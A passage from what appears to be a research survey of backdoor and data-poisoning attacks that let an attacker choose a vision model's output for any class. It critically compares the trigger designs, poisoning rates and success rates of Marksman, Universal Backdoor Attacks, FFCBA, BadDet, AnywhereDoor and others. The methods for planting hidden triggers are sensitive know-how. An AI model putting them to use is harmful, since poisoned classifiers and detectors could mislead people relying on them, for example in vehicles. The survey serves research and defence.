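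An adversarial generator can't change the victim model, so it has to find changes to the image that the model already associates with the target. The C-GSP paper suggests that its perturbations work because they contain strong patterns typical of the target class. Learning such patterns for every class was too hard for a single generator, according to the survey, so C-GSP divides the classes into groups. A backdoor generator's task is easier because the victim model is trained at the same time, so the generator can use any pattern the model can learn to recognise. This would explain how one generator can target all 200 classes of TinyImageNet with an ASR of 99.9%.

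Doan and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of generator are more closely related. They found that a trained Marksman generator could also be used to backdoor other classifiers, and conjectured that training it approximates generating adversarial examples, which often transfer from one model to another. They left the question for later work, and their experiment can't settle it because the other classifiers were also trained on images containing the triggers.

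As a direct test, Huang and colleagues ran Marksman's triggers on a clean model, using CIFAR-10 and one target class. They compared these triggers with a BadNets patch and with ordinary targeted perturbations computed for each image on a separate clean network.

| Change added to the image | ASR on a clean classifier |
|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial perturbation | 74.82% |
| Marksman trigger | 0.63% |
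| BadNets patch | 0.52% |

The triggers had no apparent effect. In the same paper, a clean classifier of this design mislabels 5.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, an average of 0.63% for each of the nine wrong classes, so a score of 0.63% is about what one would expect without a trigger. The adversarial perturbations also had to transfer from one network to another, and they succeeded on three out of four images. In this test, Marksman's triggers behaved like the BadNets patch and not like adversarial examples. The test covered only one dataset and one target, but *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports the same pattern for other backdoors, whose triggers did no better than chance on clean models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Chance on CIFAR-10 was about 10% in that paper, presumably because the count included images of the target class.

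Planting a backdoor also makes ordinary perturbations more effective. Huang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on four surrogate models. The attack success rate averaged 55.4% against a clean classifier and 89.7% against one trained with similar perturbations in 1% of its images.

All of these comparisons involve perturbations that transfer from another network. Marksman's attacker doesn't need transfer, because someone who ran the training has the exact weights and could compute adversarial examples on the finished model without planting a backdoor that a defender could find. The most informative experiment would train Marksman's generator against a clean model with fixed weights, under the same limit on pixel changes, and measure how far the ASR falls. Neither Doan and colleagues nor Chow and colleagues report this experiment.

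A high ASR on the backdoored model doesn't settle the question either, because a perturbation that reaches the target may be using the backdoor or some unrelated weakness, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* explains.

The closest evidence comes from *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019), which studies attackers who can change both the image and the model. Changing only the image makes the alteration easier to see, while changing only the model affects its answers on other images. A backdoor attack changes both, and Pang and colleagues optimised the two changes together by alternating between them, much as Marksman does.

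Changing both the image and the model worked much better than changing either alone. In one experiment on photographs of skin lesions, they capped both the change to the image and the side effects on other images. The model's average confidence in the attacker's target was about 25% when they changed only the image, about 40% when they changed only the model, and more than 80% when they changed both. On the German signs, changing the model alone lowered accuracy on other images by just 0.27 points. Nearly half of that loss went away when they also allowed a change to the image 5% as large as an adversarial example would have needed.

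Pang and colleagues attacked specific images chosen in advance, so their figures don't apply to a generator that has to work on any image and for any class. The figures do support the idea that a planted backdoor lets the attacker succeed with smaller changes to the image.

Doan and colleagues point to secrecy as another difference. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute adversarial examples for it, but producing Marksman's triggers requires the generator, which only the attacker has.

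### What the attacker has to control

Marksman and Imperio both assume that the attacker controls the victim model's training and can alter the image digitally before the model receives it.

Digital access is realistic when the attacker supplies the image file, for example by uploading a picture to a website that screens images automatically. It is much harder to get in a car, where the camera sends the image to the model and a roadside attacker can change only the scene. Marksman's trigger also depends on the image itself, so the attacker needs the picture before computing the change. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say physical tests would help show whether Marksman is a real-world threat or only a hypothetical one. BaN and cBaN produce compact patches, which an attacker could at least print and stick onto an object.

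An attacker can control training when a company outsources it or downloads a finished model. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) trains a generator and a victim model together in the same way to attack object detectors. The attacker does not always need to control training. Doan et al. and Chow et al. both found that an attacker can also use a finished generator to poison data for a model that someone else trains.

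*Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) attacks federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a central server repeatedly combines their updates. The attacker controls training only on the few devices it has taken over, and updates from the other devices tend to dilute the malicious ones. Like Marksman, Venomancer uses a generator that takes the image and the target class as inputs. Each malicious device first trains the generator with the model held fixed, then trains the model with the generator held fixed, and sends the resulting model update to the server.

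Venomancer's ASR was above 95% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 90% on a set of clothing images. In a separate comparison, its ASR reached about 90% after 1,000 rounds of training, while two older attacks that Nguyen and colleagues adapted to several targets stayed below 10%.

In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker supplied a fifth of all the updates, so describing it as controlling only 2% of the devices understates its influence. The server used ten of the 100 devices in each round, and the two malicious ones could take part every time. If the server had picked devices at random, a malicious one would have appeared about once every five rounds.

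## Reaching every class by poisoning training data alone

Marksman and Imperio assume an attacker who runs the victim model's training, so the triggers and the model can adapt to each other. A data-poisoning attacker has to fix the triggers before the victim's model exists, and can alter only a limited number of images without being noticed. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, note that single-target attacks usually alter hundreds of images, and that doing the same for every class of a large dataset would mean poisoning more than 10% of it. With two altered images per class, their attack reached most of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs.

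### Codes that similar classes partly share

In this scenario, the victim collects labelled images from the web and trains a classifier on them from scratch. The attacker can read this dataset and change some of the images and labels, but never sees the victim's model. Instead, the attacker studies a surrogate, such as a pretrained classifier that anyone can download.

The surrogate turns each image into a long list of numbers, its internal features. Averaging these over a sample of images from one class gives that class a position in feature space, and classes that look alike tend to lie close together. Schneider and colleagues compress this space to the 30 directions that best separate the classes, then give each class c a code of 30 bits. If m_i(c) is the position of class c along direction i, and a_i is the average position of all the classes, the code is

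b_i(c) = 1 if m_i(c) > a_i, and 0 otherwise.

The trigger for class c shows this code as a grid of black and white squares in a corner of the image. The triggers for two dog breeds would probably match in most squares, and those for a dog and a fire engine would match in fewer.

A made-up two-square code for two animals and two vehicles shows why this helps. The first square is white for animals and black for vehicles. The second is white for the smaller animal and the smaller vehicle, and black for the other two.

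| Class | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | White | White |
| Dog | White | Black |
| Car | Black | White |
| Lorry | Black | Black |

Suppose the training data contains many poisoned pictures for "cat", "dog" and "car", but only one for "lorry". From the first three classes, the network can learn that a black first square indicates a vehicle and a black second square indicates the larger of the two animals or vehicles. Two black squares therefore already suggest "lorry", and one example may be enough to confirm it. If each class had an unrelated random pattern, the network could learn nothing about the lorry pattern from the other three. In the real attack, the 30 directions come from the surrogate's features and may not correspond to anything a person could name.

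Schneider and colleagues call this effect inter-class poison transferability. It means that raising the average attack success rate (ASR) on one set of classes also raises it on another set that shares no classes with the first. To measure it, they put one poisoned image in each of 100 ImageNet classes and added increasing numbers of poisoned images to the other 900. The ASR on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. They found no such effect with random patterns.

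The second set can contain far fewer than 900 classes. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the ASR on the 100 classes fell only from 72.8% to 67.7% when the other poisoned images were concentrated in another 100 classes (about 45 in each) instead of spread over 900 (about five in each).

Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting one class requires protecting the whole dataset. A company could check every training image labelled "stop sign" and find only one poisoned image, while the model learns the backdoor mostly from poisoned images of unrelated objects.

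### Why random patterns overtake the codes

The table shows the ASR on ImageNet-1K, averaged over all 1,000 targets. The random squares have the same size and position as the coded ones, but their colours are unrelated to the class. In the faint version, the code covers the whole image as a see-through pattern.

| Poisoned images | Per class | Coded squares | Random squares | Faint coded pattern |
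|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give an ASR of 0.1%. The coded squares work far better than the random ones when poisoned images are scarce, but with eight per class only the random squares work perfectly. Neither kind lowered clean accuracy, which was 68.5% for a model without a backdoor and at least 68.9% for models with either kind.

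With random squares, the network has to memorise each pattern separately. Schneider and colleagues found that it did so only late in training, once it had begun to overfit, or memorise individual training images. The outcome was all or nothing, so the ASR jumps from 2.1% to 100% between 5,000 and 8,000 images. Many people stop training early to avoid overfitting, which would also prevent this backdoor. The network learns the codes gradually throughout training, however, so stopping early enough to prevent that backdoor would also leave the model noticeably less accurate on clean images.

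The attack deliberately gives similar classes similar codes, which lets it work with few poisoned images but also keeps its ASR below 100%. Although 30 bits allow about a billion codes, Schneider and colleagues say that they are too few to distinguish every one of the 1,000 classes. If two classes have the same code, they have the same trigger and the attacker can't choose between them. The results for individual classes fit this explanation. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median class had an ASR of 100%, but the worst had an ASR of zero. A longer code would separate more classes but require more poisoned images.

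The success of the random squares is surprising because ordinary patches had an ASR of 0.3% on TinyImageNet in Doan and colleagues' experiments, with only 200 classes and about 50 poisoned images for each. The patches, networks and training all differed between the two papers. Giving every class its own unrelated trigger can therefore look hopeless or perfect depending on the set-up, so its failure as a baseline in one paper is weak evidence that it can't work.

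### Making the codes harder to see

Anyone who looks through the data can easily spot black and white squares in the corner. The faint version is less obvious, but it fails with two images per class.

IU, the attack by Lin and colleagues, starts from the same codes but is designed to use much fainter triggers. It links classes with similar codes in a graph, then trains a network on this graph to produce one pattern for each class. With two poisoned images per class, its ASR was 72.0%, compared with 0.4% for the faint pattern of Schneider and colleagues. The advantage disappears with more poisoned images, and at eight per class the two methods scored 93.8% and 92.9%. IU's headline ASR of 91.3% presumably comes from more visible triggers, since Lin and colleagues found that fainter ones worked less well.

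IU also depends more on the victim's type of network. Lin and colleagues designed the triggers with a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. With two images per class, the ASR was 79.4% on a larger ResNet but only 5.1% on a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and compares them. With eight images per class, the ASR on the transformer rose to 75.4%.

Part of IU's success may come from its patterns acting as adversarial perturbations, which can work without a backdoor. IU trains the patterns to make an ordinary pretrained classifier output the target, which is also how an attacker would make adversarial perturbations. Judging by the 5.1% figure, the patterns seem to do little by themselves on a transformer, but they could do more on a clean ResNet.

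### Does the attack control 6,000 classes?

Schneider and colleagues also attacked larger datasets with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes, using 12,000 poisoned images each time.

| Classes | Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | Coded squares | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

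According to the paper's abstract, the attack can control a model with as many as 6,000 classes at a poisoning rate of 0.15%. At that size, the attack success rate is 47.31%, so an attacker who needs a particular wrong label at a particular moment would fail slightly more often than succeed. That rate is still thousands of times better than guessing and shows that the backdoor exists, but the results support a claim of reliable control only for about 4,000 classes.

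It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the number of classes, because the number of poisoned images per class also fell from six to two. On ImageNet-1K, two poisoned images per class were enough for 80.1%, which suggests that more classes make the attack harder, but that experiment used a smaller network and a different surrogate.

Schneider and colleagues expect even larger datasets to need a smaller share of poisoned images, but their results are mixed. At a poisoning rate of about 0.4%, the ASR was higher with 2,000 classes than with 1,000, but at about 0.15% it was much lower with 6,000 classes than with 1,000.

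A real attacker could poison 0.15% of the training data. The paper cites 2023 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone could poison more than this share of some web-scale datasets, for example by taking over internet domains.

### Poisoning data with a finished generator

An attacker with a trigger generator doesn't need access to the victim's training process. The attacker can train the generator privately, together with a model of their own, and then use the generator only to alter training images for the victim's model. This requires suitable data and computing power.

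Doan and colleagues tested this with Marksman on CIFAR-10 and the German signs. They froze a finished generator, used it to poison a dataset, and trained new classifiers on that dataset from scratch. The ASR was between 99.1% and 100%, even when the new classifier's design differed from that of the classifier used to train the generator.

They don't give the poisoning rate for this test, and the rate strongly affects the ASR. When Huang and colleagues used Marksman's triggers to poison 1% of the training images, the ASR was 10.8% on the German signs and below 1% on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Marksman's main experiments used rates of 10% and 50%, so the transfer test may have involved far more altered images. Huang and colleagues were comparing Marksman with their own attack, but the gap is too large to be explained by minor differences in how they ran Marksman.

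Chow and colleagues give clearer figures for Imperio. They used an already trained generator to poison TinyImageNet, changed the labels to match, and trained new models on the poisoned data. The table compares these models with one whose training the attacker controlled.

| Attacker's access | Known requests | Unseen requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the data, same network design | 95.76% | 75.42% |
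| 5% of the data, different design | 92.84% | 69.28% |
| 20% of the data, same design | 99.53% | 81.68% |
| 20% of the data, different design | 99.10% | 79.44% |
| Control of training | 99.83% | 83.75% |

The new models responded even to requests whose wording was absent from the poisoned data, so they did more than memorise particular triggers. An attacker who controls training gains only a few points over one who poisons a fifth of the images.

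Imperio may transfer more easily than Marksman because each Imperio request produces the same pattern on every image, while Marksman's pattern changes with the image. Huang and colleagues suggest that, when the attacker doesn't control training, a network can memorise a fixed pattern far more easily than it can learn to recognise a rule for generating patterns. This explanation is tentative because the poisoning rates in the two tests also differed by a factor of five.

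Five percent is still a lot of data. In TinyImageNet it is 5,000 images, or 25 per class. The same share of ImageNet-1K would be about 64,000 images with wrong labels, compared with the 2,000 that Schneider and colleagues needed. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* that poisoning alone can let an attacker make a vision-language model output chosen captions that were not in the poisoned data. Even open-ended control of the output may therefore not require control of training.

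### SFIBA: a separate place for each class

Three attacks published in 2025 also target every class through the training data, but they differ in what else the attacker needs. SFIBA, by Yin and colleagues, needs the least. The attacker needs no surrogate or knowledge of the victim's network, because the triggers differ in position and colour channel rather than in learned features. The changes to the images are very faint. The ASR was above 99% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as on the German signs.

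The number of targets depends on how many separate regions fit into the image. The region sizes that Yin and colleagues chose allowed 12 targets on CIFAR-10, 48 on the German signs and 300 on ImageNet-100. That was enough for every class in each dataset, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K would need smaller regions or larger images.

SFIBA also needs more poisoned images than the codes do. Its poisoning rate of 2.5% on ImageNet-100 is about 32 images per class. It probably needs more because learning a trigger in one place does little to help the network learn a trigger somewhere else.

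Yin and colleagues criticise Universal Backdoor Attacks, by Schneider and colleagues, for requiring precise knowledge of the victim's model. The criticism is partly fair for the ImageNet-1K experiments, where the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18 networks. On the larger datasets, however, the paper used CLIP as the surrogate for a victim of a different design. The attack success rate with 2,000 classes was still 99.73%, so precise knowledge can't be essential.

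### Positive triggers: adversarial perturbations as poison

Huang and colleagues call a trigger positive if it already moves a clean classifier's answer towards the target. A BadNets patch is neutral because it has no such effect. In their attack, PPT (Poisoning with Positive Triggers), the attacker trains an ordinary classifier on clean data and uses it to compute a targeted adversarial perturbation for each image to be poisoned. The victim's network then learns to respond more strongly to such perturbations. To attack a new image, the attacker computes a perturbation for that image and the chosen class.

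Poisoning 1% of the training images and changing their labels gave an attack success rate of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, about 85% on the German traffic signs and less than 25% on TinyImageNet. Poisoning 10% of the images increased the success rate on TinyImageNet by about 51 percentage points.

Poisoning does not account for all of this success, because such perturbations sometimes fool a clean classifier too. Huang and colleagues report, however, that they succeed much more often after poisoning. The attacker must also compute a new perturbation for every image, which gives up one of the main conveniences of a backdoor.

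The paper assumes that the attacker has the clean dataset and knows the design of the victim's network. The second assumption was unnecessary in tests with four designs on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was between 87% and 99% when the attacker's network had a different design from the victim's.

### FFCBA: leaving every label correct

All the successful attacks so far put wrong labels on the poisoned images. Clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, are harder to notice but also harder to carry out. A picture of a stop sign labelled "stop" already contains everything the network needs to learn the label, so learning a faint pattern as well would do little to reduce the training loss.

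When Huang and colleagues left the labels correct, they had to poison 10% of the images. The attack success rate was 92.2% on CIFAR-10, but only 39.8% on the German traffic signs and 24.0% on TinyImageNet. In *FFCBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to extend two existing clean-label attacks from one target to many, and got average success rates of 11.1% and 15.3%.

The attack uses a generator whose patterns indicate a class more strongly than the picture itself does. The attacker adds the "stop" pattern only to stop signs in the training data, so their labels remain correct. After training, adding the same kind of pattern to any other sign makes the model label it "stop".

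FFCBA has two versions, which differ in how the generator learns these patterns. FSBA disturbs the features of a training image and trains the generator to produce a pattern that makes a surrogate model classify the image correctly again. FMBA first trains the generator on images from other classes, to produce patterns that make the surrogate assign them to the target class, then refines the patterns on images from the target class. FSBA is faster to train, but FMBA learns from many more images per target and depends less on the choice of surrogate.

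FSBA and FMBA both reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 and a dataset of 90 kinds of animal, with only 0.4% of the training data poisoned. When the surrogate and victim models had very different designs, FSBA's ASR fell as low as 62%, while FMBA's stayed at 99% or higher.

Yin and colleagues also tested FMBA's patterns on two clean models trained on ImageNet-100, and the patterns succeeded 29.7% and 27.3% of the time. The patterns therefore work partly as ordinary adversarial perturbations, but planting the backdoor raises their success rate by about 70 percentage points.

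### Comparing the access each attack needs

The table compares the attacks on an equal footing as far as the published figures allow.

| Attack | Labels | What the attacker needs besides the data | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Backdoor | Changed | A surrogate | 0.16% | 80.1% (1,000 classes) |
| SFIBA | Changed | Nothing | 2.5–3% | Above 99% (10 to 100 classes) |
| PPT | Changed | A surrogate | 1% | 98.5% (10 classes), about 85% (43), under 25% (200) |
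| PPT | Correct | A surrogate | 10% | 92.2% (10 classes), 39.8% (43), 24.0% (200) |
| FFCBA, FSBA version | Correct | A surrogate similar to the victim | 0.4% | Above 99% (10 to 100 classes) |
| FFCBA, FMBA version | Correct | Any reasonable surrogate | 0.4% | Above 99% (10 to 100 classes) |

Poisoning rates are hard to compare here because the datasets have different numbers of images per class. FFCBA's 0.4% on ImageNet-100 and PPT's 1% on TinyImageNet both come to about five images per class, yet FFCBA's ASR was above 99% with correct labels and PPT's was below 25% with changed ones. Better triggers may explain some of this gap, but TinyImageNet also has twice as many classes and much smaller images, and FFCBA's experiments used pretrained networks. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset the two attacks share, FFCBA also did better while using correct labels and a far lower poisoning rate.

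An attacker using FFCBA or PPT needs clean images of the victim's classes as well as a way to add pictures to the training set, because both attacks start by training networks on those clean images. The images are easy to get if the victim relies on a public dataset such as the German traffic signs, but much harder to get if a car maker trains on photographs from its own test vehicles.

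## Controlling object detectors and segmentation models

An object detector outputs a list of objects instead of a single label. Each entry has a box around one object, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list can be any length. For a photograph of a street, it might contain two people, three cars and a bicycle, or it might be empty.

*ODPure* (2026) describes how a backdoor can make a detector mislabel an object, miss it or invent one. An attacker can combine these effects across objects, so the number of possible outputs grows quickly with the number of objects. With a detector that has 20 classes and a picture of five objects, each object can keep its label, get one of 19 wrong labels or go undetected. That gives 21⁵ possible outputs, or about four million, before counting invented objects. Planting a separate trigger for each would be impractical, so the designer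 of a flexible backdoor has to choose which outputs to support.

Measuring a detector's accuracy is also more complicated. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The standard score, mean average precision (mAP), measures how well a detector finds the objects of each class without adding false ones, averaged over the classes. Some researchers require an overlap of at least 0.5, while others average the score over a range of stricter thresholds, so mAP scores from different papers are often not comparable.

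### BadDet: one effect for each backdoor

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted four kinds of backdoor in object detectors. They assumed the attacker can poison the training data by changing some of the images along with their boxes and labels. For example, to make the detector miss people, the attacker adds a small chessboard pattern to the people in the poisoned images and deletes their boxes.

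The experiments used two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object and then classifies them, while YOLOv3 predicts boxes and labels in a single step. The images came from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, and MSCOCO, which has 80. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of backdoor, with "person" as the target class throughout.

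| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A "person" appears around the trigger | 10% | 95.4–98.3% |
| Regional mislabelling | The object next to the trigger becomes a "person" | 30% | 59.4–88.2% |
| Global mislabelling | Every object in the image becomes a "person" | 30% | 47.4–75.7% |
| Disappearance | The person next to the trigger vanishes | 20% | 55.3–80.0% |

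Making a detector report a person who isn't there is the easiest of these attacks because the detector only has to recognise the trigger. Making a person vanish is harder because the trigger has to cancel out the features of someone who is there. The same triggers made fewer than 5% of people vanish on clean detectors, so the backdoor did not work simply because the triggers covered people up.

The four backdoors also differed in how well they survived fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues backdoored detectors on MSCOCO, then trained them further on clean PASCAL VOC images. Generation still succeeded more than 92% of the time and disappearance more than 50%, but both kinds of mislabelling fell below 20%. Mislabelling depends on what the detector has learned about the original object as well as the trigger, and the two datasets define some classes differently. After fine-tuning, the trigger made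 the detector label 38% of cars as people but only 5% of televisions, a class that in PASCAL VOC also includes computers and monitors.

With regional mislabelling or disappearance, an attacker can choose the victim at inference time by placing the trigger next to it. But the backdoor fixes the effect and the target class, so an attacker who wants a different effect has to plant a different backdoor.

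Later attacks have broader effects. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Luo and colleagues extended disappearance in 2023 from one chosen class to objects of any class. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another attack, Detector Collapse, which can cause mislabelling, disappearance and generation at once across a whole scene, but this doesn't let the attacker choose among them.

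### Five kinds of request in AnywhereDoor

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose an object detector's output at inference time. Ka-Ho Chow, one of its co-authors, had led the work on Imperio. As in Marksman, the attacker trains a trigger generator along with the victim model. The table lists the requests that the generator accepts for a detector with K classes.

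| Request | What the detector should output | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | No objects | 1 |
| Remove one class | Everything except objects of that class | K |
| Mislabel everything | Every box, with the wrong label on each | 1 |
| Mislabel one class as another | Every box, with one class relabelled as the chosen class | (K − 1)² |
| Invent objects | The real objects and some extra ones | 1 |

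These numbers add up to K² − K + 4, which is 384 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 6,324 for the 80 classes of MSCOCO. This total is slightly too low, because any of the K classes can turn into any of the K − 1 others, which makes K(K − 1) ordered pairs, or 380 for PASCAL VOC instead of 361. The total should be K² + 3, or 403 for PASCAL VOC and 6,403 for MSCOCO.

Lu and colleagues implemented "mislabel everything" by giving each object the next class in the dataset's list during training, much like the all-to-all backdoors in classifiers, so the attacker can't choose the labels. To train the model to invent objects, they copied every real box with its label and shifted or resized the copy at random. The attacker can therefore ask for extra objects but can't choose their classes or positions.

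### Building hundreds of triggers from a few parts

A detector would struggle to memorise 384 unrelated triggers and still do its normal job. AnywhereDoor reduces the load by splitting each request into a removal part and a generation part. Each part is a list with one entry per class, where 1 means "include this class" and 0 means "leave it out". For a detector that knows only people, cars and buses, in that order, some requests would look like this:

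| Request | Removal list | Generation list |
|---|---|---|
| Remove people | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Label people as cars | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Label people as buses | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Label cars as buses | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The generator has two halves, one for each list. If r is the removal list and g is the generation list, the combined pattern is

P(r, g) = G₁(r) + G₂(g),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two halves. To turn people into cars, the attacker enters "person" in the removal list and "car" in the generation list. G₁ outputs the pattern for removing people, G₂ outputs the pattern for generating cars, and the attacker adds the two together. The same "remove people" pattern also helps turn people into buses, and the same "generate cars" pattern helps turn buses into cars.

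The detector therefore has to learn only K + 1 removal patterns and K + 1 generation patterns, presumably one for each class and one for all classes together. That makes 42 patterns instead of 384 on PASCAL VOC, and 162 instead of 6,324 on MSCOCO.

The detector also has to learn how to respond to combined patterns. If it applied the removal pattern for people and the generation pattern for cars separately, the people would vanish and cars would appear in unspecified places. The training labels for this request therefore keep each person's box where it is and change only the label to "car". From many such examples, the detector learns to relabel objects when a removal pattern and a generation pattern appear together. When Lu and colleagues removed this design, the attack success rate dropped considerably for all five kinds of request.

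### Tiled triggers and balanced sampling

Marksman's trigger is a single pattern the size of the whole image, which suits a classifier because it uses the whole image to choose a label. Many detectors examine smaller regions separately, and a region around a pedestrian might contain only a fragment of the pattern. AnywhereDoor's generator instead outputs a small square patch, which the attacker repeats across the image so that a region usually contains at least one complete copy. The changes are faint, with each pixel value changing by at most 0.05, the same limit as in Marksman and Imperio.

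AnywhereDoor needs a different patch for each request, but the patch doesn't depend on the image, so the attacker can compute it once per request and add it to every frame of a video. *DETOUR* (2026) describes AnywhereDoor as using a single trigger that works at arbitrary locations, which is true only for a single request.

The training data also makes the attack harder. PASCAL VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses, and Lu and colleagues found that the most common classes were the hardest to attack. Different objects also appear in the same image. If the trigger in a training image is meant to remove chairs and a person is sitting on one, the person's box stays in the labels. This trains the detector to find people when a trigger is present, which works against triggers meant to remove people.

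AnywhereDoor therefore chooses the images to poison as training proceeds. It favours images that contain common classes, so that the detector is trained enough on attacks against them, and avoids images full of objects that have already appeared unaltered in many poisoned examples. Without this sampling, requests aimed at a particular class failed. Those requests also lost the most effectiveness when Lu and colleagues replaced the tiles with a full-size trigger.

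### Results by detector and dataset

Lu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and the transformer-based detector DETR. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of request and how much the backdoor lowered mean average precision (mAP) on clean images.

| Dataset and detector | Clean mAP (loss) | Remove all | Remove one class | Mislabel all | Mislabel one class | Invent objects |
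|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | 53.1 (2.8) | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| PASCAL VOC, DETR | 61.0 (2.9) | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 | 38.1 (1.9) | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| MSCOCO, Faster R-CNN | 29.2 (2.7) | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| MSCOCO, DETR | 22.0 (3.2) | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% | 99.3% |
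| MSCOCO, YOLOv3 | 26.1 (1.2) | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% | 49.0% |

The attack fails more often when the attacker wants more precise control. Making the detector miss every object nearly always works. Hiding one chosen class often works on PASCAL VOC, but only slightly more than half the time on MSCOCO. Making the detector label one chosen class as another is less reliable still, with a success rate of 31% to 60% on MSCOCO.

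On MSCOCO, the backdoored DETR scored 3.2 points lower on clean images than a version without the backdoor, which scored 25.2. That is a loss of about 13%, which a buyer who knew what score to expect might notice.

Lu and colleagues also adapted BadNets and Marksman to Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. BadNets had worked well when its only target was making people vanish, but with the full set of targets it succeeded in only 9.7% of attempts to turn one chosen class into another. Marksman succeeded in 32.5% and AnywhereDoor in 80.6%. Both older attacks also left the detector with a slightly lower clean mAP. Marksman had an ASR of almost 100% on classifiers with up to 200 classes, so the number of targets can't be the only reason it did worse here. Its full-size pattern probably loses much of its effect when the detector processes one region at a time.

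### What the success rates count

*AnywhereDoor*'s results for mislabelling one class as another may cover far fewer targets than the attack is supposed to support. The main text describes hundreds of combinations on PASCAL VOC, but according to the supplement, these tests used only five classes: people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. That gives 20 ordered pairs. These classes matter most on a road, but the results don't show that the attack works on other classes, such as mislabelling a sheep as a sofa.

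Mislabelling may have worked less well on MSCOCO partly because of small objects. Chan and colleagues blamed small objects for the lower ASR of regional mislabelling on MSCOCO, and Lu and colleagues also used lower-resolution images for MSCOCO than for the other dataset. A larger number of class pairs can't explain the difference, because the same five classes were used for both datasets.

The scoring rules are generous in places:

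- An attempt to turn a person into a car succeeds if a "car" box overlaps the person's original box by more than 0.5. The "person" box doesn't have to go away, so a detector that reports both would count as a success.
- An attempt to mislabel everything succeeds for an object if no box with the original label remains in its place. As the published algorithm is written, an object that vanishes altogether also counts as mislabelled.
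- An attempt to invent objects succeeds if the detector reports more boxes than it did on the clean image. One extra box of any class, anywhere in the picture, is enough.

Because of the last rule, the scores of 98% and 99% for making nonexistent objects appear are much less impressive than they look. Chan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a box of the right class appeared at the trigger's location, and they still scored above 95%, although their backdoor had to learn only that one effect.

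None of these scores falls when the attack disturbs objects it was supposed to leave alone. If an attacker asks for people to vanish and some cars vanish too, the ASR for removing people is unaffected. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that AnywhereDoor sometimes disturbs other objects, especially when the request concerns a common class such as people.

### Limits of the control

With AnywhereDoor, an attacker can target a class of objects but not an individual object. For example, they can make every pedestrian vanish from the detector's output, but can't remove only the one stepping into the road. Lu and colleagues say their attack doesn't cover a similar case, or changing the size or position of a real object's box. The tiles contribute to this limit because every part of the image carries the same request.

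*CIS-BA* (2025) comes closer to controlling objects individually. It uses spatial triggers, which depend on how objects in the scene relate to one another. In one test on YOLOv3, it attacked a person and an umbrella in the same videos. The attacks mislabelled both, made both vanish, or mislabelled one and made the other vanish. Success rates ranged from 95.41% to 99.99% and were lowest when both had to vanish.

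AnywhereDoor also requires the attacker to control the victim's training. Half of the images in every training batch contained triggers, and the generator kept changing the triggers as the detector learned.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a finished generator works with a new detector. They froze generators trained with one detector and used them while training another. Clean mAP and most success rates changed little, though success rates fell more for requests aimed at a particular class. Faster R-CNN and DETR could use each other's generators without much loss, but YOLOv3 did noticeably worse with a generator from either.

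Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's design in advance. However, the new detector still learned from images with triggers, so the test doesn't show that the generator can control a detector without a backdoor. If half the images were again poisoned, the test also doesn't show that a realistic data-poisoning attack would work.

### Choosing what vanishes from a segmentation map

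Semantic segmentation models give every pixel a class, such as road, car or person, instead of drawing boxes around objects. Such a model can't leave an object out, because every pixel needs a label. To hide a car, an attacker makes the model label the car's pixels as road. The ASR is usually the share of the victim's pixels that get the target label.

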